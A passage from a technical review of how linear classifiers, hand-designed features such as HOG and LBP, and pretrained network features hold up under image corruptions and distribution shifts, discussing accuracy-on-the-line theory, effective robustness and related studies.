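effective robustness = corrupted accuracy − Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + offset)

The slope and offset come from a large set of ordinary models tested on the same corruption. All four models in the table have an effective robustness of zero. A model that scored 95% on clean images and 90% on corrupted ones would have an effective robustness of +2.5 points. Miller and colleagues take the term from Taori and colleagues' earlier work on ImageNet. They recommend that anyone proposing a method to improve robustness report both accuracies and show where the model lies relative to the line.

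Miller and colleagues point out that random guessing can raise a model's effective robustness. Suppose the 95% model from the table has its answers replaced by coin tosses on half of the images. Its clean accuracy falls to 72.5% and its corrupted accuracy to 68.8%. The line predicts a corrupted accuracy of 66.2% at that clean accuracy, so the coin tosses give the model about 2.5 points of effective robustness, as much as the real improvement in the previous paragraph. This happens because mixing in random answers moves the model along a path that is straight on plain accuracy axes but curves above the line on probit axes. Effective robustness is therefore meaningful only alongside the corrupted accuracy itself.

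The measure also requires the models to fall close to a line. Under Gaussian noise, the typical distance from the fit is three quarters of the overall spread, so a model's height above the fit mostly reflects which other models happened to be in the collection.

### A theorem that produces a line

Miller and colleagues prove that, in one idealised setting, linear classifiers must lie close to a line. The setting has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each image is a list x of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ, where μ is a fixed vector. The numbers vary independently, each with standard deviation σ. The classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, with no constant term.

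The shift changes the images in two ways:

- The mean vector becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one.
- The standard deviation becomes γσ.

The direction Δ must be independent of θ, which rules out a shift designed to fool a particular classifier. The theorem then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) √(2 log(2/δ)/d)

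so the classifiers lie near a line with slope α/γ.

The proof uses the noise formula from the worked example. The score has mean yθ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so the clean accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)) and its probit is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Rescaling the mean by α and the standard deviation by γ multiplies this probit by α/γ, whatever the weights are. The random direction adds a term proportional to θ·Δ/‖θ‖, which is small because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one.

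The size of the deviation depends on the parameters. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with d = 100,000, σ = 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the deviation is 0.14 on the probit scale, so a linear classifier with 95% clean accuracy should score between about 84.5% and 90% after the shift. The logistic and ridge classifiers in the simulation followed the predicted line closely, as did nearest neighbours and random forests, which the theorem does not cover.

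Kim, Sun and colleagues restate the result, without the random direction, for images whose numbers may vary by different amounts and may be correlated. The line is exact if the shift multiplies all the means by one constant and all the standard deviations by another. Halving the contrast of every image, for example, halves both, so the slope is 1 and a linear classifier without a constant term loses no accuracy, as with the dimmed strip in the worked example.

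The theorem doesn't explain why the fog line is so straight, because fog does more than rescale pixels. Miller and colleagues say that a full theory would have to distinguish fog from Gaussian noise based on the images themselves. Their theory does offer a reason for the failure under noise.

### Why Gaussian noise breaks the line

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so broad patches of light and dark vary much more from image to image than differences between adjacent pixels do. Each of these patterns is a direction in pixel space, and the *covariance* of the images measures how much they vary in each direction. Isotropic noise, the kind in CIFAR-10-C, adds the same variance in every direction, which hardly changes the broad patches but can swamp the fine differences. Two classifiers with equal accuracy on clean images can differ in how much they rely on broad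 patches and on fine differences.

A constructed example with two features shows the effect. The first feature has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second feature's scale is ten times smaller, but the two are equally informative on clean data because each class mean is one standard deviation from zero.

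For weights w₁ and w₂, the accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((w₁ + 0.1w₂) / √(w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂))

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the features, 1 and 0.01 on clean data. Weights of (1, 10) make the most of both features. The top of the fraction is 2 and the bottom is √2, which gives 92.1%. Weights of (1, 1) nearly ignore the second feature and give 86.3%.

Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to both variances. The first grows by a quarter, to 1.25, and the second grows 26-fold, to 0.26. With weights (1, 10), the denominator rises from 1.41 to 5.22, and accuracy falls to 64.9%. With weights (1, 1), the denominator rises only from 1.00 to 1.23, and accuracy is 81.5%.

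| Weights | Clean | Equal noise on both features | Noise in proportion to the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 92.1% | 64.9% | 87.6% |
| (1, 1) | 86.3% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| (1, 0.48) | 85.2% | 82.0% | 80.4% |

The models in the first two rows are both linear, receive the same features and differ in only one weight. Under equal noise, the model that was better on clean data loses 27 points and the other loses 5, which leaves the first much worse than the second. A finding that linear classifiers are robust or fragile under noise may therefore depend on how the classifier was trained.

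The noise in the last column has the same total variance, but it is split between the two features in proportion to their own variances, 100 to 1. All three models keep their order under this noise. It multiplies both variances by the same factor, so the models lie exactly on a probit line.

For a general covariance Σ and isotropic noise of variance s², the squared ratio of the clean probit to the noisy one is

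1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ)

A line through zero would require this number to be the same for all weight vectors θ, which is possible only if Σ has equal variance in every direction. In the example, the number is 13.6 for weights (1, 10) and 1.5 for weights (1, 1).

Miller and colleagues tested the covariance explanation on CIFAR-10 by replacing the isotropic noise with Gaussian noise that has the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. This noise looks more like smooth, cloudy blotches than grain. The R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good support for the explanation, because the test used real models and the theory had predicted the direction of the change. However, the two noises had similar magnitude but may not have done equal harm. If the cloudy noise harmed the models less, their accuracies also had less room to differ.

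*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) takes a related approach to linear probes, which are linear classifiers on the outputs of a pretrained network. It compares a probe's weight vector with that of a probe suited to the shifted data, weighting each direction by the data's covariance. A linear fit between this similarity and performance on the shifted data had an R² of 0.98. Using within-class instead of total covariance made the relation S-shaped and lowered the R² of the linear fit to 0.83. In the two-feature example, the within-class similarity to the best weights for noisy data is 0.42 for the weights (1, 10) and 0.98 for (1, 1), which agrees with their accuracies on noisy data. This measure could predict a linear model's response to a corruption better than its clean accuracy does, but it requires data with that corruption.

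### Regularisation under noise

The better weights in the example don't have to come from luck. Ridge regression chooses them if its penalty is strong enough. With labels of ±1, unlimited training data and independent features, it gives each feature a weight proportional to

mean / (variance + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 the weights are in the ratio 1 to 10. With λ = 0.1 they are equal. With λ = 0.25 they are in the ratio 1 to 0.48, as in the last row of the table. These are the best possible weights for noise of variance 0.25, because adding noise and adding the penalty change the formula in the same way. They give up 6.9 points of clean accuracy and gain 17.1 under noise.

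In the worked example on the eight-pixel strip, shrinking all the weights by the same factor did not make the classifier more robust to noise. The penalty helps here because it shrinks the second weight far more than the first, which rotates the decision boundary. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the distance from each class mean to the boundary grows from 0.20 with weights (1, 10) to 0.78 with weights (1, 1).

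Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 500 features, ten with a variance of 1/200 and the rest with a variance of 1/2. If the class means are about equally large in all features, those ten hold two thirds of the usable information on clean data. After adding noise of variance 1/8, the value in their list of settings, they hold about 9%. (Their description elsewhere implies a noise variance near 0.49, which would reduce that share further.) The logistic and ridge classifiers that did well under noise had the stronger penalties on squared weights.

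Logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights did not do well. Miller and colleagues don't explain this in detail, but a likely reason is that the penalty allows a few large weights as long as most of the others are zero, and noise does the most damage when large weights fall on low-variance features. Calling a linear baseline "regularised" is therefore too vague, because the kind of penalty can determine how well the model withstands noise.

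Input scaling can matter as much. Dividing each of the two features by its standard deviation over the whole dataset makes them identical on clean data, so ridge regression gives them equal weight whatever the penalty. These weights are (1, 10) in the original units, so the penalty provides no protection. Miller and colleagues rescaled each CIFAR-10 pixel this way, but that probably does less harm with photographs, because their low-variance directions are mostly differences between neighbouring pixels. Those differences stay small when each pixel is rescaled separately.

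The benefit of a stronger penalty also depends on the corruption. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, changing the ridge penalty by 16 orders of magnitude moved the classifier along the common line, so a stronger penalty produced no effective robustness. Under isotropic noise, the theory predicts that a stronger penalty moves the classifier off the line. Consistent with this, Tripuraneni and colleagues found that small random-feature models did best with a stronger penalty when the shift was hard. Choosing the penalty by clean accuracy alone will tend to give a classifier close to the weights (1, 10).

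### Bringing deep networks back to the line

The theorem concerns linear classifiers, but the last layer of a deep network is also one, computing weighted sums of features from the earlier layers. Kim, Sun and colleagues checked whether the conditions for a line hold for these features. In networks trained on clean CIFAR-10, they compared the features of clean images with those of images containing Gaussian noise. If noise only rescaled the class means, the clean and noisy means would have a cosine similarity of 1. The average similarity was 0.69 for the means and 0.75 for the covariances.

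They then adapted the networks to the noisy images without using any labels. The simplest method changes the batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. It replaces the values stored during training with values from the current test images. The similarities rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and the R² of the probit line rose to 0.99 from either 0.18 or 0.39 (the paper gives both figures, apparently because it swaps two results in one place). The theory also predicts the slope from the change in the size of the features. It gave 0.75, and the fitted slope was 0.76.

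This match is stronger evidence than the high R² alone. Many things could make a set of models more alike, but the theory allows only one slope. The evidence is still indirect, because adaptation changes a network in several ways and Kim, Sun and colleagues do not offer a full proof.

Network design also affected the result. Without adaptation, networks with no normalisation layers had an R² of 0.29. Networks with layer normalisation, which computes its mean and standard deviation separately for each image, reached 0.56. Adjusting only the final linear classifier of a network without batch normalisation gave 0.80, compared with 0.99 from updating the batch-normalisation values. Kim, Sun and colleagues suggest that the features may have stayed misaligned when only the classifier changed.

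When models lie close to a line, their losses under corruption are predictable but can still be large. After adaptation, the networks lay close to a line on ImageNet photographs with shot noise, but they still lost about 40 points.

### When higher clean accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy

Of the models with weights (1, 10) and (1, 1), the one that does better on clean data does worse under noise, so a rising line cannot describe them. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in real data. Their main case is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for tumour detection. The training images come from some hospitals and the shifted test images from another, where staining and scanning differ. Miller and colleagues had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception because models with 95%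 accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the new one.

Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained only the last layer of each, a linear classifier, for one to ten passes through the data with ten seeds each. Within nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals and lowered it on images from the new one. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals varied little, so they also trained sets of 24 linear classifiers with a penalty that pushed the members of a set to rely on different features, which gave a wider range. Across these classifiers, accuracy on the familiar hospitals and the new one rose together up to a point, after which one rose as the other fell.

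They also show how a study can miss the pattern. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band, with similar clean accuracy and widely varying shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues' results on Camelyon17 partly fit this account. Averaging over ten training runs left their R² at 0.39, but stopping each run at its best accuracy on the familiar hospitals raised it to 0.77, so training length explained much of the scatter that the random seed did not.

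Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets. They attribute these to features that predict the label in the training data but mislead on the shifted data, such as a background that goes with one class in training and another in testing. The two-feature example needs no misleading feature, because its second feature still indicates the right class under noise but becomes too faint to be useful. Image corruptions may more often work this way, since noise or fog has no connection with the label.

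Miller and colleagues suggest selecting the model with the best clean accuracy where the linear trend holds. Teney and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance whether it holds, and that a study which keeps only the best models on clean data can never discover that it doesn't. The objection is sound, though Miller and colleagues explicitly limited their advice to cases where the trend holds. Teney and colleagues concede that they cannot say how common inverse patterns are.

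A linear fit to average accuracy can also hide such patterns. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test images for subsets on which models with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In one dataset of objects in different artistic styles, the largest such subset had 250 of 3,929 images.

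A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to select the images and a different group to measure the final correlation. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on subsets of the most frequently misclassified images, so difficulty alone did not produce the negative correlations. They did not test CIFAR-10-C, and it is an open question whether its fog images contain a similar subset. They may, because Teney and colleagues cite earlier work that found a group of CIFAR-10 images, named CIFAR-10-Neg, on which more accurate classifiers do worse.

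*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a related 2025 paper, concludes that a clean rising line on a benchmark meant to reveal reliance on misleading features suggests that the benchmark contains no harmful shift. On that view, the eight straight lines for CIFAR-10-C reflect the corruptions as much as the models.

Other work has narrowed down when a line appears. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that the correlation can become almost perfectly negative when models memorise wrongly labelled training examples and the data contain many features irrelevant to the task. A larger dataset can make this worse. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped curve instead of a line when the training data contain a misleading correlation. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data from several sources, where the link between source and label changes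 between training and testing. Accuracy on the worst-off group in the original data did not predict the same measure after the change, although that result comes from only five training runs. The size of the change did predict worst-off group accuracy well, so testing one model at several strengths of a shift may be more informative than testing many models at one strength.

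## The same linear classifier on pixels, hand-designed features and pretrained features

In the two-feature example, one weight determined how well a linear classifier withstood noise. The features can matter just as much. A linear SVM can take raw pixels, a list of edge directions or the outputs of a network with hundreds of millions of weights as input, and the same corruption changes each of these differently. Keeping the classifier linear and changing only its input helps to separate the effect of the features from that of the classifier.

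### Histograms of oriented gradients

Before deep networks became standard, most image classifiers relied on features that engineers had designed by hand. Paranhos da Costa, Contato and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise*, tested linear SVMs on two of the most widely used kinds. One is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records roughly where an image has edges and which way they run. Their version has five steps:

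1. At each pixel, subtract the left neighbour from the right one and the upper neighbour from the lower one. The two differences give the strength and direction of the brightness change.
2. Divide the image into cells of 16 × 16 pixels.
3. In each cell, sort the pixels into eight directions and add up the strengths in each.
4. Divide the cell's eight totals by their overall length, the square root of the sum of their squares plus a small constant.
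5. Join the results from all cells into one list.

Adding the same amount to every pixel cancels out in the first step, and halving the contrast almost cancels out in the fourth. HOG should therefore resist uniform changes in brightness and contrast, as long as they don't push pixels to pure black or white. It also tolerates small shifts. If an image moves two pixels sideways, about seven in eight of its vertical edges stay in the same cell. Large shifts remain a problem because a shift of 16 pixels moves every edge into the next cell, where the classifier has different weights.

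An isolated outline keeps its total strength after blurring if it stays within its cell, because the horizontal differences across a single brightness step of height h add up to 2h whether the step is sharp or gradual. Thin lines and fine texture lose strength because blur averages their light and dark sides together.

Noise does more damage to HOG. Edge strengths are never negative, so the spurious edges that noise creates add up over a cell instead of cancelling. On a scale of 256 grey levels, noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives a blank cell a total edge strength of about 4,500, or about 570 in each direction. A sharp vertical edge of 100 grey levels running the height of the cell contributes 3,200 in one direction, so it still stands out. At a standard deviation of 50, the noise contributes about 2,800 in each direction, nearly as much as the real edge.

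The fourth step, normalisation, can make this worse. The original HOG normalises cells together in blocks of 2 × 2, so a blank cell beside a strong edge keeps small values. Paranhos da Costa and colleagues normalised each cell separately, which scales up even faint noise in a blank cell until the vector of its eight totals is about as long as that of a cell with a real edge.

### Local binary patterns

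Local binary patterns (LBP) describe texture. For each pixel, the method compares eight surrounding pixels with the centre and writes 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each that is darker. The eight digits form a code:

code = Σ s(gₚ − g_c) 2ᵖ

where g_c is the centre pixel, gₚ is neighbour number p, and s is 1 for zero or positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The version in the 2016 study treats rotated codes as the same. It also gives a separate count only to "uniform" codes, which change between 0 and 1 at most twice around the circle, and puts the rest in one shared bin. With eight neighbours, this reduces a whole image to ten numbers.

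A histogram over the whole image contains no positions, so shifting the image hardly changes it. The codes depend only on which pixel is brighter, so uniform changes in brightness or contrast have no effect unless they clip pixel values.

LBP is extremely sensitive to faint noise because it ignores the size of a difference. In a blank area, every neighbour equals the centre and every code is eight ones. Independent noise makes the centre pixel equally likely to have any rank among the nine pixels, so only one code in nine is still all ones. About 45% of the codes fall into the shared bin for irregular patterns. These shares are the same for weak and strong noise, as long as rounding to whole grey levels doesn't remove the noise.

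Stronger noise then also reverses comparisons in areas with real texture. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 reverses the comparison between a neighbour and the centre 36% of the time if the neighbour is five grey levels brighter, but only about once in 5,000 comparisons if it is 50 levels brighter.

*Noise Sensitivity of Local Descriptors vs ConvNets* (2018), a study of face recognition, describes LBP as sensitive to noise and changes in illumination. LBP is unaffected by a brightness change that is the same for all pixels, but light from one side of a face can reverse which of two neighbouring pixels is brighter. Of the corruptions in the standard test sets, fog with uneven haze should therefore harm LBP more than plain brightening does.

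### Linear SVMs trained on clean and noisy photographs

Paranhos da Costa and colleagues used two collections of photographs. Corel has 10,800 images in 80 classes, and Caltech101-600 has 100 images in each of six classes, such as airplanes, bonsai trees and watches. They made 15 noisy versions of each collection, using five levels each of Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The Gaussian noise had standard deviations from 10 to 50, and the impulse noise affected each pixel with a probability of 10% to 50%. They trained a separate linear SVM on every version, choosing its settings by cross-validation, and tested each SVM on all versions.

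This design addresses a question that a test of clean-trained models cannot answer: does noise remove the differences between classes from the features, or does it only move the features to where the old classifier no longer fits? Retraining the classifier on noisy images splits the loss into two parts:

clean − corrupted = (clean − retrained) + (retrained − corrupted)

Here "retrained" is the accuracy of the same kind of classifier trained on features of images with the same corruption. The last bracket is the loss that a better-placed linear boundary could have avoided. The other bracket is the loss that remains because a linear rule can no longer separate the classes as well using these features.

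With HOG and LBP features, SVMs trained on clean images scored lower as the noise grew. For a given kind and level of noise, the best SVM was usually the one trained on the same noise, but even that one scored below an SVM trained and tested on clean images. Paranhos da Costa and colleagues conclude that noise made the classes less linearly separable. They report F1 scores, which combine missed images and false alarms, as heatmaps with a different colour scale for each collection, so the order of the results is clearer than the size of the gaps.

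HOG and LBP do not cause all of the remaining loss. Impulse noise that replaces half the pixels destroys information that no features could recover. A classifier trained on only 100 images per class may also need more examples when the features are noisy.

They also tried cleaning the images first, with a median filter or with non-local means, which averages similar patches from nearby parts of the image. This generally helped when the training and test images had the same noise and cleaning. It didn't match the results on clean images, probably because the filters also removed detail; the median filter covered 11 × 11 pixels, enough to erase most fine texture. SVMs trained on cleaned images did badly on noisy ones, so the cleaning has to be the same in training and use.

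HOG scored higher than LBP on both collections, but the ranking depends on the task. In *Comparing LBP, HOG and Deep Features for Classification of Histopathology Images* (2018), an SVM on LBP features classified clean tissue images with 90.5% accuracy. The best result with HOG was 34.4%, and the best with features from VGG-19, a deep network, was 81.1%. Tissue types differ mainly in texture, which LBP was designed to describe, and have no fixed layout for HOG to use.

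The choice of image region can also affect accuracy under noise. Castrillón-Santana, Lorenzo-Navarro and Ramón-Balmaseda (2015), in *Descriptors and Regions of Interest Fusion for Gender Classification in the Wild*, used HOG to classify people in photographs as male or female. Under strong Gaussian noise, HOG did worse on a tightly cropped face than on a picture of the head and shoulders. Their classifier was an SVM with an RBF kernel, so this result is more about the features than about linear classification. On clean images, this type of SVM scored 88.2% with HOG and 77.9% with 100 numbers summarising the raw pixels. It scored 81.1% when HOG was also reduced to 100 numbers, so much of HOG's lead came from having more features.

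### Why a linear SVM on HOG is not linear in the pixels

Bristow and Lucey (2014), in *Why do linear SVMs trained on HOG features perform so well?*, rewrite HOG as a function of the pixels. They square the edge strengths, a common variant, and leave out the contrast normalisation. The squared difference of two pixels is

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² = xᵢ² − 2xᵢxⱼ + xⱼ²

which is a weighted sum of products of pixels. Adding up squared differences within a cell produces another weighted sum of products. If z is the list of all products of two pixels, the HOG features are therefore Lz for some fixed matrix L, and the SVM's score is

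score = w·(Lz) + b = (Lᵀw)·z + b

This is a quadratic classifier, so an SVM on HOG has the same form as an SVM with a quadratic kernel on the raw pixels, except that L determines which combinations of products have a small penalty. The penalty ½‖w‖² becomes ½uᵀ(LᵀL)⁻¹u, where u = Lᵀw holds the weights on the products. Strictly, the inverse does not exist for most versions of HOG, because they produce far fewer numbers than there are pairs of pixels. The SVM therefore cannot represent most quadratic rules. For example, an 80 × 80 image has about 41 million ordered pairs, while HOG with 18 directions and 4 × 4 cells gives about 7,200 numbers.

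The eight-pixel strip from the worked example shows what the squares add. No linear classifier on its pixels can label every shifted copy of A and B correctly. A linear classifier on one HOG-like feature does much better:

score = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)² − 3, summed over pixels 2 to 7

The sum is 4 for A and 2 for B, and shifting the image one pixel to the right or adding 0.3 to every pixel doesn't change either sum. Halving every pixel reduces the sums to 1 and 0.5, so the classifier labels both images B. HOG's contrast normalisation is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

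Noise causes a worse failure. When each pixel gets noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, squaring raises the sums by 3 on average, to 7 for A and 5 for B. The classifier's threshold is 3, so it will usually call both images A. Retraining could move the threshold to about 6, but the sums now have standard deviations of 4 and 2.8 and overlap heavily. Most of the loss comes from the feature, since the linear SVM on raw pixels makes only 7.9% errors under the same noise. Changing the features while keeping the classifier linear therefore fixed the failure under shift but made the failure under noise much worse.

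Bristow and Lucey tested how misalignment affects the classification of facial expressions in photographs. They moved, rotated and resized the faces by increasing amounts, then trained linear SVMs on raw pixels, on HOG and on products of nearby pixels. The SVM on raw pixels did poorly with any amount of training data, while the one on HOG reached its best accuracy with only about 1,500 examples. The SVM on products of nearby pixels gained roughly ten points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in data and came within 3% of HOG at 150,000 examples. HOG's advantage came partly from its squared terms, which any quadratic classifier has, and partly from its built-in pooling, which meant the SVM didn't have to learn to handle misalignment from examples.

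In their other test, the classifiers had to tell natural images from random noise with the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail. The pixel classifier failed, while a linear classifier on local products was almost perfect. "Linear" describes only the last step in each of these models, so we can't infer much from it about which images a model can tell apart.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning

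A pretrained network provides learned features instead of hand-designed ones. One can train a linear probe on the network's fixed outputs, or fine-tune the network by adjusting all of its weights to the new training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts. These included photographs from another collection, satellite images from other continents, and sketches or paintings of familiar objects, but no synthetic corruptions such as noise or blur.

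Most of the networks had learned from unlabelled images or, for CLIP, from captioned images. The probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. Kumar and colleagues chose the settings of both methods using data like the training set, and kept the shifted data for testing. They also tried training a probe and then fine-tuning from there.

| Method | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on shifted data |
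|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that were meant to reproduce the original collections. Fine-tuning led by almost ten points on the new CIFAR-10 images. The probe's average lead came mostly from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which contain other artistic styles or unusually difficult photographs. It led by 18 to 24 points on those three shifts, but by an average of only 1.2 points on the other seven.

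Kumar and colleagues explain the result by *feature distortion*. Fine-tuning changes the features in the directions that the training images cover and leaves the rest alone, so the final classifier ends up suited only to the changed ones. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the model is

prediction = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Pretraining has found the perfect feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, but x₂ is zero in all the training images. A linear probe trains only v, which reaches 1, and its predictions are correct on all inputs. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together, and with very small steps it stops at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Their product is 1, so every training prediction is correct, but b₂ hasn't changed, so the weight on x₂ is 0.79 instead of the correct 1. Fine-tuning from the probe's solution, v = 1, avoids this distortion because the training error is already zero.

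They prove a general version for networks with two linear layers, good pretrained features and test data that extend beyond the directions in the training set. Experiments on real networks partly matched the theory. In an animal-recognition task, fine-tuning moved the features of training-like images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference was small but in the predicted direction. Training the probe before fine-tuning reduced both to about 0.001. Stopping fine-tuning at its best point on the shifted data raised its average accuracy to 61.3%, still below the probe's 67.1% under the same stopping rule.

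The argument does not apply directly to noise. In the example, x₂ is part of the correct answer, and the fine-tuned model fails because it responds to x₂ too weakly. If x₂ were pure noise, that weaker response would make the fine-tuned model more robust than the probe. The 2022 results are good evidence that probes can do well on new kinds of pictures, but they don't show that probes withstand corruption better than fine-tuned networks do.

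### Pretrained features under corruption

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained linear probes on vision transformers, including four with 307 million parameters each that had been trained in different ways. ViT was trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on unlabelled ones, and AIMv2 to predict the next part of its input. The table gives the accuracy of probes on each network's final layer.

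| Network | CIFAR-10 | Contrast | Motion blur | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 76.2% |

Odonnat and colleagues treat each corruption as a separate dataset here and first describe training on clean images in a later experiment, so they probably trained each of these probes on images with the same corruption it was tested on. If so, the scores correspond to "retrained" in the formula above and measure how much class information a linear classifier can still find in the features.

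AIMv2 and DINOv3 differ by less than one point in accuracy on clean images and are equal on motion blur, but they differ by 12 points on speckle noise. Both were tested on the same noisy images with the same type of classifier, so the difference must come from the features and not from information that the noise destroyed. As with small networks on digits, similar clean accuracy did not ensure similar behaviour under a particular corruption.

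A probe's accuracy also depends on where it reads the network. For AIMv2, using the best internal location instead of the final layer raised accuracy by 4.4 points on speckle noise and 0.3 points on clean images. In the later experiment, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 and tested them on five corruptions. As the severity increased, the best location moved to earlier layers and its lead over the final layer grew. Parts of a network can thus retain useful information that its final layer has lost. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers picked each location by its accuracy on the test images. Some locations also output more numbers than the final layer, which gives the probe more weights.

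*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) also compares AlexNet with a linear classifier on pretrained features, but the two were trained on different data. On ImageNet photographs with reduced contrast, AlexNet scored 8.4% and the linear classifier scored 52.4%. The classifier used features from a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. It was trained on low-contrast photographs with their correct labels, whereas AlexNet was trained only on clean photographs. The 44-point gap therefore combines the effects of better features and more suitable training, and the experiment has no DINO classifier trained on clean images to separate them.

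In a companion experiment, linear classifiers on DINO features, each trained and tested on the same kind of image, scored 64.0% on clean photographs, 58.6% on brightened ones, 52.0% with reduced contrast, 40.1% with Gaussian noise and 30.9% with glass blur. Even with matching training, scores were 24 points lower with noise and 33 points lower with glass blur than on clean photographs. Retraining the same linear classifier on a similar number of images would probably not recover these losses.

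Jeon and colleagues also trained the linear classifier on AlexNet's guesses instead of the correct labels, to test whether a strong model can learn from a weak one. This classifier scored 8.5% on low-contrast photographs, almost the same as AlexNet. The one trained on correct labels had scored 52.4% with the same features, images and form of classifier. Good features make a robust linear classifier possible, but it still needs suitable training to learn the right weights.

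### Clusters that break into fragments

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) studied how corruption rearranges the features. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and took its last-layer features for 200 test images, 20 from each class. They linked any two images whose features were closer than a chosen distance and counted the resulting clusters.

On clean images there were 33 clusters, and on average 87% of a class lay in its largest cluster. Under the strongest Gaussian noise there were 128 clusters, and that share fell to 37%. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 68.3%. The other three corruptions tested, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, also split the classes into fragments at high severity.

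Athreya and Rosen conclude that the classes shatter rather than mix, because about 95% of the images still belonged to a cluster dominated by their own class. The classes clearly fragment, but it is unclear whether they also mix. With 128 clusters for 200 images, many clusters must contain a single image, which always matches its own cluster. In their results for the network's first layer, clean images formed 199 clusters and scored 100% on the same measure, before the network had separated the classes at all.

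A linear classifier can still classify a fragmented class correctly if all the fragments are on the correct side of the boundary. The drop to 68.3% shows that many images crossed a boundary. Retraining the last layer on noisy images would show how many of the misclassified images a new boundary could classify correctly, but Athreya and Rosen did not try this.

Their results also include a ResNet-50, which was more fragile than the transformer. Impulse noise on 10% of the pixels reduced the transformer's accuracy from 96.0% to 62.0% and the ResNet's from 89.5% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. Both networks end in a linear layer, so that layer's form cannot explain the difference. The networks differ in architecture, clean accuracy and the number of images used for fine-tuning, any of which could have contributed.

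### Corruptions in the pretraining data

Training only on clean images guarantees that a classifier using raw pixels, HOG or LBP has not learned from corrupted ones, but a pretrained network may have learned from them during pretraining. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of web images, and easily found pictures resembling the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test set. A network pretrained on such a collection may recognise blurred dogs because it was trained on many similar pictures.

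They therefore designed six corruptions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. Networks that did about equally well on the older corruptions differed widely on these. The new test images were also further from LAION than the older ones, at about 70 compared with 40 on a measure of distance between sets of image features.

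This supports the suspicion of prior exposure but doesn't prove that exposure caused the good scores. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each new corruption so that either people or a standard vision transformer could do no better than guess, which partly explains the lower accuracy on the new images. A direct test would be to pretrain the same network twice, once with blurred and noisy images and once without, and compare linear probes on the two versions.

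Even if such images were removed from the collection, pretraining would still include altered ones. DINO's training procedure, for example, randomly blurs images and changes their colours, and trains the network to produce similar outputs for the altered copies. A linear probe on DINO features can benefit from this training even if the probe itself was trained only on clean images. Comparing the probe with a linear SVM on raw pixels therefore reflects differences in training history as well as in features.

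## Kernel machines and small networks under worst-case perturbations

Models can rank differently when an algorithm searches for the most harmful small change to each image instead of applying noise, blur or a shift. Tibo and colleagues' SVM did much worse than a small network on corrupted digits, but in a recent comparison under such worst-case perturbations, kernel machines, which include the RBF-kernel SVM, mostly held up better than small networks.

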